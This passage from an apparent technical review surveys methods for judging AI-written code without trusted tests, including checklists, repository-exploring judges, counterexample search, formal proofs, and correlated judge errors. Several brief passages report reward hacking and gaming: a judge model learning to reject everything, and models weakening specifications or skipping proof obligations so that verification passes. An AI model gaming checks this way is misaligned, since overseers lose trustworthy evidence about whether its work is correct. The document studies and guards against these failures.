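| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist achieved 63% of the possible improvement for the first agent and 56% for the second. It also beat tests that an agent wrote and ran, which suggests that running code is of limited use when nobody has verified the expected results. It beat simply asking GPT-5 by about 18 to 20 issues out of 500.

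Exploring the repository accounts for some of that lead. When Sonnet wrote checklists from the issue alone, the success rate fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's. For Qwen3-32B, this left the checklist slightly behind the plain GPT-5 judge. For example, one criterion written without the code was about targeting the right "code paths", while the version based on the repository named the class and method to change.

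The strength of the model writing the checklist mattered more. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists for its own patches, the success rate was about 45%, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 54.2% with Sonnet's checklists. Most of the benefit therefore came from a stronger model supervising a weaker one, which isn't possible for patches by the strongest agents. SWE-bench issues and their fixes are also public, so Sonnet may have remembered some of them.

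Some patches passed the tests but scored below 0.7. To find out why, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the failed criteria with the human fix and the tests for 100 issues. It judged 54% of the failures substantive, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It dismissed the other 46%, for instance because the criterion required one particular solution. Their blog post on the method, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), concludes that checklists are "often right" when they disagree with tests.

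The audit is weaker evidence than that. GPT-5 had also marked the patches, so it was partly checking its own work. The 54% is a share of failed criteria, not of patches, and "substantive" includes complaints about unrelated edits that may do no harm. Human fixes that passed every test averaged only 0.82 on Sonnet's checklists, so correct patches routinely lose points. The Matplotlib patch shows that a checklist can catch a fault the tests miss, but the audit can't show how often this happens.

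### Questions, a search and a verdict

Dockerless also explores the repository, but it does so with a known solution in hand. It is a 9-billion-parameter model that works in three steps:

1. It reads the issue and the human fix, and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break.
2. For each question, a copy of the model searches the repository with commands that can read files but not change them. It returns an answer with the relevant files and line numbers.
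3. The model reads the issue, the human fix, the agent's patch and the answers, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Its score is the probability of 1 as a share of the two.

Dockerless uses the human fix throughout, so it isn't reference-free. It doesn't need a working environment, but someone must already have solved the issue. It can judge attempts at solved issues, which is useful for training agents, but it can't judge the first fix for a new bug.

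Exploring the repository lets Dockerless accept fixes that differ from the human one. In another Matplotlib issue, about the colour of a text label, a correct patch put the new logic in one line, while the human fix added a separate variable. An earlier trained scorer, which didn't look at the repository, gave the patch 0.035. Dockerless confirmed that the patch covered both axes of the chart and gave it 0.996.

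Zeng and colleagues compared Dockerless with general-purpose models that saw the same issue, human fix and patch but didn't explore the repository. On 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 81.0 out of 100, and GPT-5.4 had 75.9. On 276 patches from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages, Dockerless had 72.1, GPT-5.4 had 59.5, and Kimi-K2.5, the best general-purpose model on that set, had 63.9.

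Part of the gap may come from GPT-5.4 giving only a 0 or a 1, which leaves many pairs of patches tied, while Dockerless gave a graded score. Without any questions, Dockerless still reached 78.3 on SWE-bench Verified, so exploration accounts for only 2.7 points of its 5.1-point lead there. More than four questions didn't help. With 500 patches, each AUC has a standard error of about 2 points, so these smaller differences are uncertain.

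A judge that explores a repository without seeing the human fix can still be far too lenient. In *Agentic Interpretation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 128 patches, half of them incorrect, from repositories newer than the models. The agents could read the tests but not run them. The researchers computed F1 for rejections rather than acceptances, and GLM-5 scored 0.256. If at least half of its rejections were right, it caught at most about 17% of the incorrect patches.

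They then added a program that blocks any verdict until the model has recorded an analysis of each sampled test, citing a real line of code. The program also prevents the model from accepting a patch after predicting that a test will fail. This raised GLM-5's score to 0.543, a large improvement but still below the 0.667 that rejecting every patch would have scored. The program checks that the cited line exists, but not that the model has understood it.

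### Training an agent on the verdicts

Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless to train a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-9B. First they collected 16,000 attempts on a bare Linux system and fine-tuned the agent on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest. Then they ran reinforcement learning, with either Dockerless or real tests supplying the reward. The table gives the share of issues solved on three benchmarks:

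| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuned on Dockerless's choices | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Then rewarded by Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Then rewarded by tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The fine-tuning result is good evidence that the scores are useful. An agent trained on 4,000 attempts chosen at random did worse on all three benchmarks, with 58.2%, 44.3% and 32.0%.

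The reinforcement learning result is harder to interpret because neither reward had much effect on this benchmark. Training with Dockerless raised the agent's score from 60.6% to 62.0%, and training with tests raised it to 62.4%, which are gains of seven and nine issues out of 500. Each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, and a much worse reward might have scored nearly as well. Training also lasted only 50 steps, which gave the agent little time to discover what kinds of incorrect patch Dockerless approves. The experiment shows that a judge that never runs the code can supply rewards for a short run without training collapsing, but not that the judge is as good as tests or would remain reliable over a longer run.

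The agent trained without working environments also did worse in some languages than the average suggests. After fine-tuning, its solve rate was 7.0 percentage points lower in Rust and 13.3 points lower in C than that of an agent trained with them. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because it lacked the compiler error messages for these languages, although two languages are too few to be sure.

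Dockerless saves the work of setting up each repository, but it doesn't save time on each verdict. It took about three minutes per patch, which is longer than running the tests but short compared with the 38 minutes the agent took for an average attempt.

### Trained judges still depend on tests

Each trained scorer got its idea of correctness from execution labels:

| Judge | Sees besides the issue and patch | Execution labels used to train it | Sees the human fix |
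|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | The agent's full record | About 100,000 records | no |
| R4P | Three other patches | 14,628 patches, before balancing | no |
| Agentic Rubrics | A checklist based on the repository | None for the main version | no |
| Dockerless | Answers from the repository | Patches for 3,700 issues | yes |

These judges therefore still depend on tests. They apply what tests established in some repositories to others, which may be well worth doing because a label obtained once by running tests can inform any number of later verdicts. Agentic Rubrics used unmodified general-purpose models, so it needed no such labels, but evaluating whether it worked still required tests.

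Errors in the labels can transfer too. To train Dockerless, Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model judge patches and kept only the examples where its verdict matched the test result. If a weak test suite passed an incorrect patch, this filter kept reasoning that approved the patch and discarded reasoning that found the bug. Shum and colleagues removed issues that no agent had solved, partly because their tests might be unfair. Removing them helps with tests that reject correct patches, but not with tests that accept incorrect ones.

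The accuracy figures all come from repositories that have tests, so transfer to projects without tests, where it matters most, is largely untested. Those projects may have less documentation, older code and less consistent conventions, and a judge that relies on reading the surrounding code could do worse on them. Xu and colleagues leave training on such projects to future work.

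## Verdicts backed by counterexamples or proofs

The judges described so far return an opinion. If R4P approves a patch, a person who doubts the verdict can only reread the code or ask another judge. Some judges also return evidence that people can check without trusting the judge, such as an input on which the code fails or a proof that the code meets a formal specification.

### One failing input is enough

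Correct code gives the right result on every legal input, so a single legal input with a wrong result proves the code is wrong, however the judge found it. Failing to find such an input does not prove that the code is correct, because the judge may have missed one.

The value of a failed search for a counterexample depends on the share of programs that are correct and on how often the search succeeds on incorrect ones. Suppose a third of the programs are correct. If the judge finds a counterexample for 92% of the incorrect ones, a failed search raises the probability that a program is correct from 33% to 86%. If it finds one for only half of them, the probability rises to 50%.

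Whether an input is a counterexample also depends on the specification. Anyone can check that the median function returns 3 on [1, 2, 3, 4]. That is wrong if the specification requires the average of the two middle values, which is 2.5, but right if it requires the upper middle value. If the specification is only "return the median of a list", the input reveals an ambiguity but doesn't show whether the function is wrong. Checking that the median changes sign when every number does won't resolve the ambiguity, because a correct function for the upper middle value fails that check too. The input must also be valid, so a crash on the empty list counts only if the specification allows empty lists.

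### Hunting for failing inputs

Programming contest sites can check counterexamples automatically. On the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site, users can try to "hack" each other's accepted programs by submitting an input meant to make them fail. The site first runs a validator, a program that checks whether the input obeys the problem's limits. It then runs a reference solution and the targeted program on that input and compares their outputs. For problems with several right answers, a custom checker decides whether the targeted program's output is acceptable.

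*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, a benchmark built from the site's records. Its easy set for this task has 479 programs that failed the standard tests, and its hard set has 1,046 that passed them before a user found a counterexample. With one attempt per program, Gemini 3 Pro found counterexamples for 61% of the easy set and 44% of the hard set. When Deng and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-5.5, a newer model, it found them for 79% and 77% without tools.

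Repeated attempts are especially useful here because the site's check identifies the attempt that worked, while a judge that gives 100 opinions offers no way to tell which are right. With up to 100 attempts per program, Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of 100 programs sampled from the hard set. However, Xu, Zhou and colleagues estimate that heavy repeated sampling costs about $1 per program, or $100,000 a year for the site's 100,000 submissions, while running ordinary tests costs less than $500 a year.

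They also gave models 5,060 programs that had passed every known test. GPT-OSS-120B, a model with downloadable weights, found inputs that made more than 10% of them fail. The researchers favoured problems with many past hacks, so the rate for all accepted programs is probably lower. Each success corrects the label of a program that the tests had wrongly accepted. Expert programmers also examined 600 counterexamples that *CodeHacker* generated, and found that every one was legal and exposed a fault.

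Every program in UOJ-Bench's easy and hard sets is faulty, so a judge that rejects everything gets a perfect score for its verdicts. Deng and colleagues built USACO-JUDGE partly to avoid this problem, and a third of its programs are correct.

### How ARBITER reviews a program

ARBITER is the judge that Deng and colleagues trained to back its rejections with counterexamples. A review works as follows:

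1. ARBITER receives the problem statement and one candidate program. It doesn't see the official tests, a reference solution or the validator.
2. It investigates in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run Python and shell commands. For example, it can write a slow but simple solution and compare its output with the candidate's on random inputs.
3. It submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and, if it suspects a fault, a short Python program that prints one input. Code that doesn't compile needs no input.
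4. An outside system generates the input, checks that it is legal and runs both the candidate and a reference solution on it. ARBITER doesn't learn the result during the review.

ARBITER found the faults in the two officially accepted USACO programs described earlier. It compared the one with the unnecessary loop against a brute-force solution on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answer. It then examined the program's running time, identified the loop and generated an input that triggered it. The outside system confirmed the failure.

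An acceptance has no evidence of this kind. In another review, ARBITER accepted a program after finding no difference from brute force on 100,000 random cases and measuring a running time of 0.088 seconds on a very large input. The verdict was right and the reasons were good, but random tests had also found nothing wrong with the program with the slow loop.

### Paying for evidence instead of verdicts

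Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER by reinforcement learning on 20,000 programs, starting from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For an incorrect program that compiles, the reward has five parts:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Rejecting the program | 0.05 |
| Submitting an input generator that runs | 0.05 |
| Producing a legal input | 0.10 |
| Making the program fail on that input | 0.75 |
| Naming the right type of failure | 0.05 |

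Accepting a correct program earns the full 1.00. A correct diagnosis earns no credit because no program can check it. A valid counterexample to an officially accepted program earns an extra 0.10, so evidence is rewarded more than agreement with the tests.

This scheme removes the shortcut that ruined the earlier run, in which ARBITER was rewarded only for its verdicts and learned to guess "reject" with little testing. Rejecting everything without a counterexample would now earn about 4% of the possible reward, instead of 85%.

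Accepting every program would earn 15%, because the scheme can't require proof that a program is correct. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each false acceptance. With this penalty, the share of acceptances that were right on the hard tier of USACO-JUDGE rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that ARBITER accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

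The table shows how tools and training changed the results. The first row covers USACO-JUDGE, and the second also includes UOJ-Bench:

| Measure | No tools | Tools | Tools and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | 65.11% | 71.41% | 87.41% |
| Incorrect programs broken | 16.10% | 40.61% | 62.67% |

Training improved both measures greatly. On the hard tier, though, about one in six programs the final model accepted was incorrect, and it rejected a third of the correct ones. Without tools, GPT-5.5 did better than ARBITER, with 92% accuracy on USACO-JUDGE and counterexamples for 82% of all the incorrect programs. But ARBITER is a much smaller model, and its output costs about half a cent per review, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5.

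### Diagnosing, choosing and repairing

A counterexample shows that a program fails, but not that the judge's explanation is right. To check the explanations, three competitive programmers independently assessed 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses of programs written by GPT-OSS-120B. They agreed on every one, and found 332 correct, 65 incorrect and 3 too vague to be useful. Of the 65 incorrect diagnoses, 37 were claims, made without a counterexample, that a program with full marks had a bug.

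Among the 163 correct diagnoses of an actual bug, 82% identified the code responsible and 54% also described how to fix it. For programs that compiled, the counterexample worked in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was correct and 10.3% of cases where it wasn't. A working counterexample is therefore good evidence for the explanation that comes with it, but a judge can find one and still misunderstand why the program fails.

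ARBITER's verdicts can also help choose among several attempts at the same problem. Qwen3-30B wrote 64 programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, and ARBITER reviewed each program eight times. Picking a program at random solved 66.2% of the problems, while picking one of the programs ARBITER accepted most often solved 84.6%. A perfect choice would have solved 86.3%, so ARBITER achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement. On the harder OJBench, ARBITER raised the share of problems solved from 28.9% to 46.3%, and a perfect choice would have reached 50.0%. The best earlier method solved 73.7% on LiveCodeBench and 34.9% on OJBench, though the methods used different amounts of computation.

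A diagnosis of the fault was more useful for repairing programs than a failing input. Deng and colleagues gave a model its own faulty program, ARBITER's verdict, and either the diagnosis or the code that generates the failing input. Scores were higher with the diagnosis in ten of twelve comparisons, and adding the generator to the diagnosis brought no consistent benefit. Repairing a program depends on knowing what to change, and the failing input mainly helps someone who doubts that the program is wrong.

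They then tested repair on the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. With ARBITER's feedback, GPT-OSS-120B reached an expected score of 385 points, above the gold-medal threshold of 361. When it instead used some of its submissions to get feedback from the official judge, it reached 335.

ARBITER reviews programs without trusted answers, but its training required them. Official tests supplied the labels for its training programs, and reference solutions determined which counterexamples earned a reward. Contest problems also define legal inputs precisely. Even so, experienced programmers had to write a validator for each of the 39 problems in USACO-JUDGE, and custom checkers for six of them. Few ordinary software projects have anything similar. In the hospital reporting system imagined earlier, people could disagree about whether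 a strange patient record is a legal input.

Even without a reference solution, a counterexample can save a person work. Instead of reading the whole function, they can look at the input [1, 2, 3, 4] and the answer 3, and decide whether that is what they wanted. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a tool called TiCoder that works this way. A model proposes programs and tests, the user approves or rejects the tests, and the tool uses those decisions to discard or rank the programs.

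### What a proof adds

A proof can show that code is correct for every legal input, which a failed search for counterexamples can't. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified code, divides a verified program into the implementation, the formal specification and the proof that connects them. Software checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or model that wrote it.

Dafny is a programming language with such a checker built in. The programmer states what a function may assume about its inputs (preconditions) and what it must guarantee about its result (postconditions). Loops usually need an invariant, a statement that stays true after every repetition. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, illustrate this with a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. The postcondition is that the total equals n(n + 1)/2, and the invariant is that after i repetitions the total s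 equals i(i + 1)/2. Dafny has to confirm three things:

- **At the start**, i and s are both 0, so the invariant holds.
- **At each repetition**, the loop adds i + 1 to the total, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, so the invariant still holds.
- **At the end**, i equals n, so the invariant becomes the postcondition.

Dafny passes proof steps to an automated solver for logical formulas. Verus does much the same for Rust code. In Lean, the person or model writes out more of the proof.

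A proof establishes that the code meets the formal specification, but a failed proof attempt doesn't establish that the code is wrong. The code may be correct and the proof attempt may just lack a good invariant.

Models have become good at writing these proofs. In AxDafny, a model writes code and a proof, receives the checker's error messages and tries again, up to 20 times. On DafnyBench, where the code already exists and the model has to restore missing invariants and other hints, AxDafny succeeded on 92.7% of 782 programs, compared with 86.2% for the best earlier system. Breen and colleagues also translated 250 contest problems into Dafny. For these, the model had to write both the program and the proof. AxDafny succeeded on 56.4% of them, including 28% of the hard ones, whereas GPT-5.5 succeeded on 11.6% overall with one attempt per problem.

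A model asked for a proof could make the task easier by weakening the specification or telling Dafny to assume what it should prove. AxDafny therefore rejects any answer that drops one of the original conditions or uses a command that skips a proof. A second model checks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term in the specification so that it is always true, so even this system relies partly on a model judge.

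Breen and colleagues then ran the verified programs on the original contest tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, only 38 passed. The other 89 all ran out of time or memory, partly because Dafny's translation into Python is slow, but none gave a wrong answer. The proofs covered correctness but not speed, because the specifications had no speed requirement.

### Whether the specification is right

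A proof only shows that code meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. For example, a common definition of a median requires that at least half of the numbers be no larger than it and at least half be no smaller. The faulty median function meets this definition on every non-empty list. For [1, 2, 3, 4], it returns 3, and three of the four numbers are no larger than 3 while two are no smaller. A checker could therefore verify the function with a sound proof.

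Specifications can be much weaker than this. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that a checker accepts a specification whose only postcondition is "true", which allows any result. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how common empty specifications are in one existing method for generating verified Python code. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the model, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval's tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked properties such as termination, but not whether the answers were right. Most of the code was fine, since 92.6% of all the programs passed HumanEval's basic tests, but the evidence for that came from the tests and not the proofs. The method's prompt included an example without a postcondition, and the model probably copied that pattern.

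Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a separately written specification. When it produced Rust code, 11.5% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust, but the specification can also be flawed. In their example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but if the specification requires only that the result be at least zero, a function that always returns zero passes.

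A judge has a harder task because it must write a specification for code that may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models a task description and a C program, and asked for a formal specification of what the task required. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were incorrect and should fail verification against a faithful specification.

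Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a usable specification that was classified as faithful. The true share may be higher for GPT-5.5, because the researchers' automatic test couldn't classify 303 of its specifications. When an incorrect program passed verification, the model had more often copied the program's behaviour into the specification than written a specification that was too weak. For the median function, copying would mean requiring the result to be the element at position n/2 of the sorted list. The proof would then be easy, but it would show only that the code returns that element, not that the element is the median.

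These figures also show how well the method would judge code if it accepted every program that passed verification. With GPT-5.5, it would accept 25% of the correct programs (126 of 500) and 4% of the incorrect ones (33 of 903). If half of the code were correct, about 87% of the accepted programs would be correct, far fewer than the word "verified" suggests. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, so current models might do better with it on. They also found that a method based on reasoning about the program in ordinary language predicted correctness better.

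People make mistakes in specifications too. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three coding agents examine CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks with human-written Lean specifications. They found 80 specifications that were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. In 48 of these, the problem was how the requirement was expressed in Lean. A typical error was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For example, if a median function's specification is "the list is non-empty and the result is its median", it is false for the empty list whatever the function returns, so no function can satisfy it for every list.

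Other errors made the specifications too weak, and the proofs alone often didn't reveal them. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote code and proved it correct against 34 of the flawed specifications. But the same agents found the flaws when they compared the specifications with the task descriptions, so models can help check specifications as well as code.

Half is an unusually high share of errors. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found problems in 16 of 188 specifications (8.5%) in another Lean benchmark. It also reports that random testing caught errors in two model-written specifications that a model judge had approved. Running examples against a specification is therefore a useful check on the judge's verdict, as it is for code.

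For many programs, checking a specification is much easier than checking the code. A sorting function must return the same items in order, which takes a line or two to specify, while a fast sorting algorithm can take hundreds of lines. For the median function, the specification is about as long as the code, so a proof saves the reader little work.

No proof can show that a specification matches what somebody wanted. *Intent Formalization* calls the user the only oracle for that. One way to make the user's job easier is to have models write several formal versions of the same request and look for inputs on which the versions disagree. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that such disagreements can reveal plausible readings of an ambiguous task, but can't show which one the user meant. For example, somebody still has to choose if one version requires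 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and another requires 3.

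## Checking a judge when there are no labels

All the accuracy figures so far rely on something to compare the verdicts with, such as tests, a reference solution or human ratings. A team that has none of these can still have a model write the same program several times, or show one program to several judges, and compare the results. If the results differ, something must be wrong. Agreement is much harder to interpret, because models can make the same mistake.

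### When two programs disagree

*Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement between two programs that a model writes independently for the same task. Both programs run on the same randomly chosen input, and the incoherence I is the probability that their outputs differ. The error E is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output on such an input.

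Suppose each input has exactly one right output. If the two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the chance that the first is wrong plus the chance that the second is wrong, which is E + E. So I ≤ 2E, or

E ≥ I / 2

Suppose a model writes many median functions and, when given [1, 2, 3, 4], 70% of them correctly return 2.5 and the other 30% return 3. Two functions chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. This is the incoherence, and the error rate on this input must be at least half of it, or 21%. The true error rate is 30%. If 70% of the functions returned 3 instead, the incoherence and the bound would be the same, although most of the functions would be wrong. If all of them returned 3, both would be zero even though every function would be wrong.

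Valentin and colleagues tested the method with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 inputs made by altering the benchmarks' test inputs. Of the tasks where some of a model's programs were wrong, the programs disagreed on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. The researchers therefore claim to find about two thirds of incorrect programs, though the method only flags tasks and doesn't show which programs are wrong.

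Writing more programs helped more than trying more inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, the detection rate was 40% with two programs per task, 72% with ten and 81% with fifty, while the cost of generating them rose from under $2 to $44. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 added only about six percentage points. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the rate from 54% to 80%, because the programs became more varied.

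Ranking the models by incoherence also gave almost the same order as ranking them with reference solutions. The rank correlation was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 4 Opus, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when the models differ that much. Incoherence is much less useful for estimating a model's actual error. On MBPP, the average incoherence was 12%, which guarantees an average error of at least 6%, but the actual average error was 30%.

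Much of the difference comes from mistakes that the programs share. On tasks where a model's ten programs never disagreed, their outputs were wrong 19% of the time on MBPP and 5% of the time on HumanEval. Some of these errors may come from vague task descriptions instead of faulty programs. More testing for disagreement can't detect shared mistakes. If 299 fresh draws of two programs and an input produce no disagreement, a tester can be 95% confident that the incoherence is below 1%, but still can't tell from this how large the error is.

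Valentin and colleagues also say that the method never produces false alarms. This claim assumes that each input has only one right output. Where the specification leaves a case open, such as the median of an empty list, two correct programs can disagree.

The same reasoning can test a judge. If a judge accepts two programs that give different outputs on a legal input with one right answer, it has wrongly accepted at least one of them, even if we can't tell which. When two judges disagree about a program, exactly one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. For example, two judges that disagree on 20% of programs can't both be more than 90% accurate. But two judges that always agree aren't necessarily accurate, because they could be making the same mistakes.

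### What a second judge adds

Suppose two judges each miss 10% of faulty programs. If their misses are independent, both miss the same program 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the rate at which each judge misses faults. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second judge then removes a little under half of the misses instead of nine tenths of them.

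| Correlation of misses | Both judges miss the fault | The judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Each judge's accuracy is the same in every row, but the pair with the highest agreement catches the fewest faults. A team without labels sees only the last column and could easily mistake the bottom row for the best result.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses whatever output most of the versions produce. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever the two agreed. Both methods depend on the teams making different mistakes.

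Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then ran on a million more alongside a trusted version.

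Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data.

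About half of the faults involved two or more programs, including programs by students at different universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ when the computer rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They warned that their result came from a single problem and might not extend to others.

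In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents in 69 combinations, using five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. When the programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

Programs written in different languages or by different agents often failed on the same inputs. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle.

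Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. The published totals imply that the remaining groups averaged about 416 failures each. A group fails only when at least two of its programs fail on the same input, so voting couldn't correct these shared failures. Voting therefore protects well against one unusually bad program but poorly against a mistake that many programs make.

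### How alike the models' mistakes are

Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested models on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

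Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. This key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. The overstatement was largest for models from the judge's own company or family. The key also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it gave no credit for questions that only they got right.

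In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models judge other models' written answers. They measured the similarity between two models with a statistic that resembles Cohen's kappa. It compares how often the models agree, including on the same wrong option, with the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B).

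Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, the verdicts of two strong judges will be less independent than those of two weak ones, although each strong judge will be wrong less often.

These two studies didn't use code, and research on bugs gives some reason to expect more variety there. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that different models tend to produce different types of bug on the same task. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 compilation and runtime errors by seven models and found that the patterns differed substantially. But compilers and crashes already reveal these errors, and the study left out code that runs but gives a wrong answer, where a judge is most needed. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes contrary evidence from research in which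 several models voted on code. The models often settled on the same plausible wrong answer, and the vote discarded correct programs that only a minority had written.

The variety of bugs also matters less for judges. Two models can write wrong code in many ways, but a judge can only accept or reject a program. Two judges that are both wrong about the same program therefore always give the same verdict, even if their reasons are unrelated.

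*Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026) directly compares AI and human judgments of code. Coding agents converted recordings of brain activity from eight neuroscience papers into a common format. Two people and two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, rated 1,236 of the decisions made in those conversions. Without a reference solution, the agents' ratings had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the human ratings, compared with 0.61 between the two people. Claude Code caught 28% of the mistakes that the first human rater had identified, and Codex caught 56%.

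Repeated runs of the same judge correlated much more strongly, at about 0.7 to 0.8. A team that checked only whether its judge repeated its verdicts would have been falsely reassured. When the judges received a human-written reference solution, their correlation with the human ratings rose to about 0.50, but their correlation with each other was 0.73. Their agreement therefore partly reflected standards that the human raters didn't share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern outside code, with judges agreeing with each other more than with the labels.

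Zhang and Branson found no evidence that it helped to have one company's model judge another's work. Many of the decisions in their data conversion task had more than one defensible answer, so agreement might be higher on code with a precise specification. Still, data conversion is closer to ordinary programming work than contest problems are.

Using a model from another company should at least prevent a judge from favouring its own code. A team can measure that favouritism without labels by using the method in *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026). Two models each write a solution, and then both judge the pair without being told which model wrote which solution. If Model A prefers its own solution 70% of the time and Model B prefers A's solution 50% of the time, the 20-percentage-point difference is their combined self-preference. A real difference in quality cancels out if both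 judges recognise it.

In tests of four pairs of models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly favoured its own solutions. The preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and type hints and gave the local variables neutral names, so it seems to have come from the surface style that sways judges in general. Removing that style is a simple precaution, but it doesn't help when two models misunderstand the same requirement.

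### Evidence that can separate two answers

A team can split the judgment into small claims and have another model check each one, instead of adding more opinions. Aly and colleagues argue that this works only if the evidence is independent of the answer under review, because otherwise the checker just rereads the answer and confirms it. They argue that when a team compares two candidates, the evidence must also differ between them.

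"The function sorts the list" is true of both the faulty median function and a correct one, so even a reliable check of that claim won't help anyone choose between them. Checking "The function returns 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]" would help, because it is true only of the correct one.

The pipeline that Aly and colleagues tested has three agents. A solver reads the problem and assesses one solution, a proposer turns that assessment into a list of claims, and a checker tests the claims without access to the solver's reasoning. The pipeline picks the solution with the larger share of confirmed claims. It scored 20.7%, compared with 73.4% for the same models asked directly.

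No stage of the pipeline reported an error, but the problem was visible in its logs, even without labels. The checker accepted 80.7% of the claims it received, and the proposer often generated the same questions for both solutions. Larger models and easier problems hardly helped, because the answers to identical questions couldn't distinguish the solutions.

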